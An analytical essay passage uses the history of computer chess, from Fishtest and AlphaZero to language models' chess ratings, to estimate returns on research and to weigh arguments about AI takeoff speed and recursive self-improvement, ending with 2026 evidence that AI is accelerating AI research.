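Fishtest also leaves out many relevant inputs, such as the work of the shogi programmers who invented the new evaluation method and the computing power behind Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero). The Stockfish project said in its September 2026 announcement of version 19 that its developers had used a Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. The boundary problem in Christiano's argument therefore affects the measurements too. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho point out that one could count only the people working on leading chess programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow measure can grow much faster because it starts from a lower base, which changes the estimated return on research.

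The same survey finds higher central estimates of r in four other areas of software, from 1.08 for linear programming to 3.54 for solving logic problems. These estimates are much less reliable than the one for chess, because each relies on a single figure for the overall rate of improvement and measures effort by the number of people publishing papers.

Applying the Stockfish estimate to earlier decades is speculative, but it suggests what might have sustained software progress. Software would have added about 4 rating points a year in the long run if research input had grown as fast as championship attendance (3.4% a year), and about 38 if it had grown as fast as the computing power of chess programs. Grace's estimate that software caused half of all progress implies about 25 points a year. So cheaper computers may have steadied chess progress both by making programs search deeper and by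 letting the same few programmers test more ideas.

### Did open source code and distributed testing speed progress up?

Chess programmers often say that sharing code made progress faster. Houdart, who wrote Houdini, told an interviewer that programmers once had to invent every part of a program themselves but could now find ideas and examples freely online. He credited two open-source programs, IPPOLIT and Stockfish, with much of Houdini's strength. Grace looked for the effect in the ratings up to 2013 but saw no recent improvement that sharing could explain.

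Her data ended just as Fishtest began. Until then, Marco Costalba had tested changes to Stockfish alone, which lucasart called "a real bottleneck" in *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, a forum thread from the launch. Testing takes so long because most changes improve a program by only a few rating points. At first, Stockfish's developers accepted a change only after 16,000 very fast games and 60,000 slower ones. If half the games are draws, 60,000 games are enough to measure the difference between two nearly equal versions to within about two points. Each slower game could last two minutes, so all 60,000 would have taken almost three months on a single processor but little more than an hour on 1,800.

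In *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, Linscott promised that more computing power would make Stockfish improve faster. In its first weeks, the testing system used up to six computers and played more than 400,000 games, he reported later in the thread. Ten years later, it could use tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the Stockfish project's announcement of version 16.

Stockfish gained 120 points in the 12 months after Fishtest began and rose to the top of the major rating lists. Some of this gain was catching up, since Stockfish had not been the leading program. How fast the best available program improved is more relevant to takeoff. The top Swedish rating rose by 44 points a year from the end of 2012 to the end of 2019, compared with 47 a year from 1990 to 2007, so overall progress did not accelerate.

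Software progress may have accelerated a little, because faster computers contributed less to the later gains. If hardware contributed half of the earlier 47 points a year, software added about 24. If hardware contributed 12 of the later 44, as the tests of Stockfish 8 suggest, software added 32. Ratings on the CCRL list, which compares programs on equal hardware, also suggest an acceleration. The best program of 2013 was 256 points above the best of 2006, a gain of 37 a year, and Stockfish gained 47 a year from 2013 to 2021. But the Stockfish figure overstates how fast the best program improved, because the 2013 version was behind the leaders.

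The pace has not obviously slowed since. When the Stockfish project announced version 17, it said the engine could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. The two versions came out about three years apart, so the computation needed halved about every 15 months.

Open development therefore seems to have sped up software progress by perhaps a third, while testing increased by far more. The true effect may be larger, because progress would probably have slowed without open development as improvements became harder to find. It is also hard to isolate, since neural networks and faster computers arrived in the same period.

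Sharing code probably also made progress smoother. When hundreds of people submit changes worth a few points each, the program's strength rises in many small steps, and rivals can copy the ideas behind them. Grace was interested in open source partly because a single group will find it harder to get far ahead if ideas spread quickly between AI developers. Rybka, which made the 2008 jump, was a commercial program, so its author had more reason to keep its methods secret.

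## What do self-taught chess systems change?

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that began with random moves and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It learned without human games or a hand-written evaluation function. The field had taken about five decades to cover the range of playing strength that AlphaZero apparently covered in those four hours. Those decades include the time researchers needed to invent the methods and wait for faster machines, while the four hours are only the training time of one finished system. The contrast is therefore weaker evidence against gradual progress than it seems. Language models, which nobody built to play chess, are now improving across the same range over several years.

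### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search, and each improves the other. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each possible move, which indicates how promising the move looks before any search. The second is an estimate of the game's result, on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

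AlphaZero's search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search that evaluates positions with the network instead of playing games out. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. At each step, the simulation favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried.

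Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60%, move B 30% and all other moves together 10%. The first simulations mostly try A. If the positions after A turn out worse than those after B, later simulations shift to B, and the 800 simulations might end up split into 200 for A, 560 for B and 40 for the rest. In training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in those proportions, so it has a 70% chance of playing B.

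The search has now corrected the network's first guess, and the next step is to train the network to make the corrected guess directly. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game to the end and then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

- **z** is the actual result of the game, and **v** is the result the network estimated.
- **π** is the share of simulations that each move received, and **p** is the probability the network had given it. The sum runs over all moves.
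- **θ** stands for the network's internal weights. The last term, scaled by a constant **c**, keeps them small.

In the example, if the network estimated +0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second term is 1.09, treating all the other moves as a single move. It would have been 0.75 if the network had given the moves the same probabilities as the search did: 25%, 70% and 5%. The adjusted network then guides the next games, so their searches start from better guesses.

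AlphaZero also combines its evaluations differently from a classical program. The classical program's alpha-beta search takes a move's value from a single position at the end of the best line, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of all the positions it reached through a move, so the network's errors partly cancel.

DeepMind used the same method and almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi, but trained a separate network for each. It ran the self-play games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips, called TPUs, and trained the networks on 64 newer ones.

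| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Total training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Earlier program overtaken | Stockfish, after 4 hours | Elmo, after less than 2 hours | The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, after 8 hours |
| Score in a 100-game match | 64–36 against Stockfish | 91–9 against Elmo | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero |
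| Rating lead implied by the score | 100 | 400 | 70 |

Elmo was the champion shogi program of 2017, and AlphaGo Zero was a self-taught Go program that DeepMind had built earlier that year.

### How far ahead was it?

In chess, AlphaZero was at most one or two years ahead of the trend. It won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none. That is a lead of 100 rating points, or about two years of progress at the usual 50 points a year, but Stockfish 8 was already a year old. Because so many games were drawn, the rating lead may understate the difference in quality of play.

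Chess programmers disputed even this lead. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, and Stockfish ran 64 parallel searches with one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already examined. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that the memory was far too small for so many searches and that the fixed minute prevented Stockfish from spending extra time on difficult moves. The hardware was also hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

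DeepMind answered most of these objections in a longer version of the paper, published in *Science* in December 2018. In a new match of 1,000 games, each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. That is a lead of about 50 Elo points, or one year of ordinary progress.

AlphaZero's result was still remarkable because it examined only 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It compensated by concentrating on the most promising moves, as Shannon's Type B programs were meant to do. But AlphaZero did not produce a jump in chess like the one in Go.

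### Learning programs before and after AlphaZero

Chess programs that learned from experience had been improving for two decades before AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues describe several of them:

| Program | Paper published | How it learned to evaluate positions | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess | 1995 | From 175 hand-written features | Won 13% of games against the program GnuChess |
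| KnightCap | 2000 | From games against a strong computer opponent, starting with human values for the pieces | Human master |
| Meep | 2009 | From self-play, starting with random weights | Beat international masters in 13 of 15 games |
| Giraffe | 2015 | From self-play, with a neural network | About international master |
| DeepChess | 2016 | From a database of expert human games | Strong grandmaster |
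| AlphaZero | 2017 | From self-play, given only the rules | Above Stockfish |

All the programs before AlphaZero combined what they had learned with alpha-beta search and its hand-written refinements. They also relied on different amounts of human help, so the table doesn't isolate progress in learning. Still, learning programs went from losing to GnuChess to beating Stockfish in about 22 years, reaching master and grandmaster level along the way. An observer in 2016 who followed only these programs would have had some warning.

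Others soon reproduced AlphaZero from DeepMind's published description. In early 2018 Gary Linscott, the creator of Fishtest, started an open-source version called Leela Chess Zero, and volunteers lent their computers to generate its training games. Leela first beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main competition for chess programs, in May 2019. Even with DeepMind's description to follow, the volunteers needed more than a year to do what DeepMind had done in a few hours.

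Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, because one as large as AlphaZero's would have slowed the program's alpha-beta search far too much. The network's inputs record which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few of these inputs, so the program updates its previous calculation instead of repeating it, and an ordinary processor can evaluate millions of positions a second. Stockfish kept its fast search and later dropped its hand-written evaluation.

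### Three clocks

"How long did chess take?" has at least three answers, because the crossing can be timed on three different clocks:

| Clock | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | How long the field's best program took to get from beginner level past the human record | 49 years (1957 to 2006) |
| Training time | How long AlphaZero took to get from random play past Stockfish | 4 hours |
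| Computation | How much work AlphaZero's chips did in that time | About 20,000 chip-hours |

Grace's argument is about the calendar time chess programs took to cross the human range. AlphaZero could not have shortened that time, because the best programs had passed the human record 11 years earlier. In four hours of training, which is a separate measure, AlphaZero covered more than the human range, going from below beginner level to far above Carlsen.

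Training time depends heavily on how many machines a developer can afford. A single TPU would have needed more than two years to generate the training games that AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUs generated in four hours. When AlphaZero played Stockfish, each TPU evaluated about 20,000 positions a second. At that rate, the 5,000 TPUs would have evaluated about 100 million positions a second in training, or 1.4 trillion in four hours. Deep Blue examined positions at about the same speed in 1997, but each of AlphaZero's evaluations required running a large neural network.

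AlphaZero also needed far more practice than any person. It had played roughly 19 million games by the time it passed Stockfish, which would take someone playing ten games a day about 5,200 years. AlphaZero learned in a short time because its hardware could play so many games at once.

The amount of computation required helps explain why nobody trained such a program earlier. If chips had doubled in speed every two years, the same four hours of training would have taken almost six months on 5,000 chips from 1997, and about 480 years on 5,000 chips from 1977. Hippke's tests suggest that a home computer of the 1990s could have run a small network of this kind, but training one would have taken far more computation.

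AlphaZero's four hours of training also doesn't include the years of earlier research on tree search, neural-network chips and Go. DeepMind reused the search settings from AlphaGo Zero without adjusting them for chess. It had also trained its strongest Go systems for about 100 times as long as AlphaZero. A developer starting with none of this would have needed years of work before the four-hour run.

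### When is training time the right clock?

If researchers already have a general method and want to apply it to a new skill, training time matters more than calendar time. The decades that programmers spent on hand-written chess methods then have little bearing on how long the next skill will take.

The best example is shogi, where programs had only recently started to beat human champions when AlphaZero overtook the strongest program in less than two hours. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first proof that one method could be both general and strong. If nobody had written an earlier shogi program, computer shogi would have crossed the whole human range in less than two hours of calendar time.

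General AI could follow this pattern. Researchers might spend decades looking for a method while AI remains below human level in most fields, and then apply it to one field after another within weeks. The historical timeline of computer chess would describe the first stage, and AlphaZero's training time would describe the second. This is consistent with Shulman's position in the 2021 conversations, where he expected gradual progress up to human level and very fast progress after that.

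AlphaZero could practise quickly only because a computer can simulate a game of chess almost instantly. If each game had taken an hour in the physical world, as a laboratory experiment or robot test might, its 19 million games would have occupied one machine for about 2,200 years, or 2,200 machines for a year. Training could therefore take much longer in fields where a computer can't check the results.

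DeepMind also trained a separate AlphaZero network from scratch for each game, so learning Go didn't help with chess, and every new game required another large training run. A general AI that reused what it knew might need much less practice for each new skill, but AlphaZero doesn't provide evidence for this.

### Language models

Language models are closer to the general systems people have in mind when they discuss takeoff. Developers train them mainly on text and then on a wide range of tasks, and any chess ability is a by-product. Although these models aren't built for chess, their training text probably includes many recorded games, and developers may also have added chess exercises.

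Early language models often broke the rules of chess. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested models on 1,000 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 50% and gave an illegal move in 13%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 7% and gave an illegal move in 46%.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, play chess much better than other language models. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves, but those without reasoning still won an average of only 0.7% of their games, while reasoning models won 45%. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its medium setting, won all of its games.

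Two other tests placed language models on a human rating scale. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* describes the first, a tournament that Google's data-science platform Kaggle ran in August 2025. In the second, the website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* matches models against chess programs of known strength.

| Test | Model | Estimated rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
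| Kolasani and colleagues | o3, low effort | 758 (Chess.com scale) | Could request the board and the legal moves |
| Chessdom | o3 | 1686 (human scale) | Text only, no tools, no checking of moves |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | About 2040 (World Chess Federation scale) | 99.7% of moves legal |
| *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* | Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | About 2130 (World Chess Federation scale) | 99.8% of moves legal |

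The two ratings for o3 differ by more than 900 points, so these figures are only rough. The tests used different scales, instructions and amounts of reasoning, and Kolasani and colleagues found that small changes in format could greatly affect how well a model played. The rating of Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model from November 2026, is based on only 13 games and could be wrong by 200 points either way. Illegal moves have become rare, but a model that makes legal moves 99.8% of the time still has about a one-in-ten chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a game of 50 moves.

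A larger set of games shows how much the leading models have improved. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 39 language models from 8,838 games they played against one another. Gemini 4 Carbon came out 717 points above o3, enough to score about 98% against it. The researchers set the weakest model's rating at zero, so the ratings are not on the human scale. Adding the 717 points to o3's estimated 1686 would put Gemini 4 Carbon at about 2400, well above the 2130 it achieved against chess programs. Games within a single group of similar players may exaggerate the gaps, as they do when Stockfish is tested against itself.

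Puzzle results are consistent with a level in this range. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions, each with a single best move. Models receive each position as text and have no access to a chess program. In December 2025 the best model from a leading developer solved less than 40%. The best score has since risen to 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, but the test changed in October 2026, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. Epoch AI also gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five people. The two best, rated 2400 and 2035, both solved 75%, and the others solved 40 to 50%. Their puzzles were slightly harder than average, so the best model is roughly level with the best two players.

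### How fast are they crossing?

Since 2025 the best language models have probably gained 280 to 450 rating points a year, six to nine times as fast as chess programs did. Both rates cover the 19 months between the release of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and that of Gemini 4 Carbon. The higher rate comes from the 717-point gap between the two models, and the lower one from the 444-point gap between ratings of 1686 and 2130. At these rates, a model would cross the whole human range in about five to seven years, and the best models would pass Carlsen's record between late 2027 and mid-2029.

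A longer baseline gives a slower estimate. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 test that put OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 1750, slightly above the later estimate for o3. That version was tested by having it continue the written record of a game, which was closer to how it had learned than answering questions in a chat. Measured from 2023, the best language models have gained about 120 to 200 points a year, and at that pace the full crossing would take 10 to 17 years. The faster estimate is probably a better guide to current models, because it starts after developers learned to train them to reason, but it depends on a short period and two uncertain ratings.

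Progress also varies between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than o3, but Plomecka and colleagues rated it 647 points lower at chess. Gemini 4 Carbon came first at chess but last of 39 models at another board game in the same study. It wrote more than twice as much per turn in that game as any other model, so a technical problem may have contributed to its low rank. Even so, a general model's skills evidently do not all improve together, which supports Grace's view that AI will cross the human range in different skills at different times.

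Language models trained specifically for chess are much stronger than general ones, but they are specialized systems, like AlphaZero. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* reports a rating of about 2630 for a Llama language model trained on chess. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a model rated 2697 that contains a network from Leela Chess Zero. Without that network, Queen's rating fell to 514, below that of a human beginner.

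All these ratings also depend on what help the tests allow. A language model that can install and run Stockfish would immediately play far above Carlsen's level without learning anything about chess. So for skills that people have already automated, how fast a general AI crosses the human range may depend less on how quickly it learns than on when it gets access to the right software.

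## Can chess say anything about AI that improves AI?

Getting better at chess does not make a program better at writing chess programs. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov, but it couldn't suggest changes to its own evaluation function, and its developers would have worked at much the same pace if it had played badly. The amount of research going into computer chess therefore did not depend on how well the programs played. In recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that makes better AI, the amount of research would depend on the AI's ability. The chess record has no example of such a loop, so its smoothness is no evidence that the loop would run smoothly. Researchers can still use the record to estimate how much progress extra research produces, which is one of the two quantities that determine whether the loop accelerates.

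### The same returns with and without feedback

In the idea production function, a program's efficiency grows at the rate θ × A^(−β) × I^λ, where A is the efficiency it has already reached and I is the research input. In chess, the research input came from outside the equation, from hobbyists' free time, sales of chess software, IBM's budget and ever cheaper computers. If AI does the research, an increase in A also increases I.

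In a made-up example, β is 0.5 and λ is 1, so doubling the efficiency makes further progress 1.4 times slower, and doubling the research makes it twice as fast. The first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and research input changes only at the end of each doubling.

| Doubling of efficiency | Fixed input | Input grows 41% a year from outside | Input doubles whenever efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
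| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 3rd | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 5th | 48 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 10th | 272 months | 12 months | 0.5 months |
| All ten | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

With outside growth of 41% a year, the extra research exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding improvements. If each doubling is worth 50 rating points, the program gains 50 points a year, as chess programs did. With feedback, improvements are just as hard to find and research is just as productive, but each doubling arrives sooner than the last. Nobody could predict this acceleration by extending the steady trend.

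Taken literally, the feedback case reaches infinite efficiency after 3.4 years. Some limit would stop it earlier, such as the supply of chips or the best possible algorithm. Yudkowsky makes a similar calculation for computer chips in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If researchers who themselves run on computers double the speed of those computers in 18 months, the next doublings take 9 months and 4.5 months, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe the numbers, but he expects research to go much faster than the old trend. Research would stay close to that trend only if chips became much harder to design just when AI took over designing them.

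### When does the loop accelerate?

Let f be the percentage by which research input rises when efficiency rises by 1%. Input is then proportional to A^f, and efficiency grows at a rate proportional to A^(fλ − β). That rate increases with A only if

f × λ > β, or equivalently f × r > 1

where r is λ/β, the return on research effort. In the feedback example, f is 1 and r is 2. In chess, f was close to zero, so even a very high return on research could not have made progress accelerate by itself.

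The Stockfish data give an r of about 0.825. If Stockfish could do its own research, with f at 1, each doubling of its efficiency would take 6% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, ten would take about 13 years. If r were 1.1, the top of the estimate's uncertainty range, each doubling would take about 3% less time than the last, and ten would take between eight and nine years. For years, it would be hard to tell the loop that is slowing down from the one heading for an explosion.

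A loop that falls short of the condition can still greatly speed up progress if something outside it keeps growing. Yudkowsky's comparison with the first nuclear reactor helps explain this. In a reactor, each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons. As Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in stages, k rose towards 1, and each time the neutron level climbed and then levelled off. When k reached 1.0006, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes.

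The product f × r plays the same role as k. When it is below 1, the loop multiplies the effect of outside growth by 1/(1 − f × r), which is about 5.7 with Stockfish's return and full feedback. Suppose the computing power available to AI researchers grows by 10% a year. If research input grew at that rate without feedback, efficiency would grow by about 8% a year. With feedback, efficiency growth would eventually reach 47% a year. Getting halfway to that pace would take about 40 years, but only four if computing power grew ten times as fast. An early acceleration could therefore come from a loop that will later settle down or from one that won't.

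### What the two sides take from chess

Yudkowsky opens his discussion of growth with the view that exponentially greater investment in AI will bring only linear gains, so self-improvement will soon peter out. The first observation he lists as one that may bear on this view is that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program linear increases in search depth and rating. His second observation counts against the view. Deep Blue was rated about 2700 on 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second, while Deep Rybka 3 reached 3202 on 2.4 billion because its software was much better. This comparison exaggerates the gain from software, since the figure for Deep Blue apparently leaves out the custom chips that did most of its chess calculations.

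The rest of his list includes computer chips, human evolution, world output and scientific papers, and he concludes that no single law of growth covers them all. He recommends looking for the causes behind each curve. For chess, this means describing how programs improve with computing resources and the hours engineers have spent on them, then asking what would happen if the engineers changed. *Estimating Idea Production* later did something close to this for Stockfish.

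He models this approach on the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of forecasts based on past correlations. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank changed its policy, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old relationship shifted. In the same way, the straight line in chess describes progress while people did the research, and it could shift if AI did the research instead.

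Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, replied that it is far too easy to invent abstractions for situations nobody has seen, and that people should first test them on familiar ones. He has a point, since *Estimating Idea Production* notes that in many fields, no available measure of research input predicts progress much better than assuming that research has no effect. Yudkowsky's method lets him ask the right question about chess, but the answer is still imprecise after a decade of unusually detailed data.

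Yudkowsky also uses chess to argue that better-designed minds are worth more than extra ones. He says a ten-year-old computer with modern algorithms usually beats a modern computer with ten-year-old algorithms. He calls this "definitely true" in chess, even though chess programmers put in far less effort than Intel. The tests of Komodo on a phone and of old and new versions of Stockfish support him, but Christiano's comparison with the 1995 champion does not, because hardware contributed more than algorithms over those two decades.

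### The argument from diminishing returns

The computer scientist Ed Felten has drawn the opposite lesson from the chess curve. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Felten responded in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that computing power and chess algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, while ratings had risen linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence will bring only linear gains in its ability to design the next one.

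Felten turned this into a formula in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After a long time T, intelligence is then roughly proportional to T × log T. This is barely faster than linear growth, because when a machine becomes a thousand times more intelligent, the logarithm of its intelligence grows only a few times larger. He didn't claim to know that machine design works this way, but he found it plausible and thought people who predict an explosion should have to show otherwise.

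The chess curve doesn't support the assumption behind the formula, because it relates a program's rating to the computation spent on playing, while the loop depends on how research effort affects the quality of the software. Felten also uses Elo, which is a reasonable scale for measuring chess, but efficiency determines how much research AI can do, and Stockfish's efficiency has grown exponentially.

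His formula also leaves out copying. If a better algorithm lets an AI researcher do the same work on half as many chips, its owner can run two copies on the original chips. Even if doubling one machine's computing power makes it only slightly cleverer, two machines can test twice as many ideas. They will duplicate some of each other's work, which a λ below 1 describes, but this reduces the gain much less than a logarithm would.

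In the philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) extends the argument beyond chess. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponentially more computing power brought linear gains at best in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over those 50 years, which he finds hard to believe. This is a good objection to the view that intelligence will grow in proportion to hardware. But these data, like Felten's curve, don't show what happens when the system being improved also does the research.

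Thorstad's other main argument does concern research. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. He says the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it. In his example, the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its rate of progress only by putting in far more money and labour.

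However, progress can accelerate even while research productivity falls. If productivity fell 18-fold while the rate of progress stayed constant, research input must have risen 18-fold, or about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That implies a return r of about 5, far above the threshold. The true return may be much lower, because this simple method also gave 2.4 for Stockfish, while a better method gave 0.825. Chip-making also needs factories, which AI researchers can't build quickly. But the history Thorstad cites as evidence of diminishing returns is compatible with returns high enough for an explosion.

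In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives a different reply, disputing the claim that AI will never have a large effect because many problems become exponentially harder as they grow. The writer Ramez Naam, for example, argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could only design one 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern points out that the AI could at least copy itself, and that Naam assumes a fixed amount of computing power when an intelligent agent could acquire more.

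Gwern also argues that small advantages add up, using chess as an example. The program Komodo, rated 3358, has an expected score of 94% per game against Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. If this were its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The essay makes a similar point about brains. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse without being 11 times as good at anything obvious, yet humans, with 113 times as many as a cat, changed the planet.

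Gwern is right that diminishing returns don't keep AI weak. In chess, computers improved steadily past every human player despite diminishing returns. But AI could have enormous effects without its progress ever accelerating, so the essay is a better reply to people who expect AI to have little effect than to Felten, who was writing about an intelligence explosion.

Christiano accepts that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI got better at improving AI the way AlphaZero got better at its games, but he expects AI to improve at research gradually, as it does at other tasks. In the 2021 chat, he asked why a self-contained civilisation of AIs would make almost no progress and then suddenly start progressing very rapidly. Yudkowsky cited the evolution of humans from earlier hominids as evidence that there is a level at which this happens. In the condition for acceleration, Christiano expects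 f to rise slowly from zero, so people would see research speeding up before AI could do it alone.

### The partial loops inside chess

Chess programs contribute to their own development, but only in narrow ways. On Fishtest, developers test each change to Stockfish by playing the modified version against the unmodified one. A stronger Stockfish doesn't speed up development, because time limits determine how long the games last and people still have to think of the changes. Testing also takes more computing time as the remaining improvements get smaller, since detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many games.

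Programs also help train other programs. Stockfish's developers used a Leela network to score the positions from which Stockfish's own network learns, so better play by one program produced better training data for another. In this case research input rises with playing strength, and f is above zero. But only the quality of the data improves. People still design the networks, write the search and decide which positions to use.

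Self-play is the strongest of these loops. AlphaZero improved very quickly at first and then slowed. It caught up with Stockfish in four hours but was only about 100 rating points ahead after nine. Its training method also stayed the same throughout. DeepMind's researchers had chosen the network design, the search method and the training objective, and AlphaZero could not change them by getting better at chess.

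AlphaZero may also have had little room left to improve. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten's next post, explains how to estimate the rating of a perfect player. A program that makes an error in 1% of positions and plays 50 moves a game will play roughly half its games without an error, and should at least draw those against a perfect opponent. It therefore scores at least 25%, which puts it at most about 200 points below perfect play. Felten used Regan's research on error rates to estimate that perfect play is around 3600, and predicted that ratings would level off within a few years. The top Swedish rating did almost level off after 2020, though frequent draws explain part of this. A loop in chess would soon have run into this limit, but nobody knows of a limit that close to current ability in AI research.

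Language models differ from chess programs because they learn skills that AI research uses. Training a model to write better code makes it better at building the software that trains the next model. A language model that suggested good changes to Stockfish would provide some of the missing feedback through its programming ability, even if it played chess badly.

### Evidence from AI that does AI research

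By late 2026, AI was measurably speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the size of this effect at one leading developer in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

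Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

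With the Stockfish estimate of 0.392 for λ, doubling the speed of progress takes almost six times the research input. If Anthropic's speed of progress doubled, then either AI had already multiplied the company's research effort several times over, or AI research responds more strongly to extra effort than Stockfish does to extra testing.

The estimate of AI's share is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

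labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Making progress 1.9 times as fast would take 3.2 times as much labour if only labour grew, but 1.9 times as much would be enough if computing power grew by the same factor. Tadepalli calculates that counting the additional computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

An explosion from software alone is also harder in Greenblatt's model. If AI supplies more labour while computing power stays fixed, f is at most 0.55, and r has to exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate. In *Estimating Idea Production*, the estimates for chess and linear programming are below 1.8, while the estimate for software that solves logic problems is above it. However, more efficient algorithms may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which has the same effect as adding computing power and would bring f back towards 1.

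A faster pace also doesn't prove feedback, since a single new technique can cause one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI progress sped up in 2024, apparently when developers introduced reasoning models. METR likewise thinks that factors other than feedback contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain that acceleration.

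Whether the acceleration will continue depends on what limits research next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

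AI is improving faster at some parts of research than at others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original results. It also reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially in the update, which adds much longer tasks. Models did worse when the update tested their judgment by having them design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers considered none of these evaluations useful.

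Thorstad calculates that if nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. So if people still need a tenth of the original time to choose experiments and interpret results, AI can speed up research at most tenfold. That would still be a far greater acceleration than any in the history of chess. The evidence so far fits Christiano's expectation that AI would speed up research before it could do research alone, but it doesn't show how fast the last stages will go.

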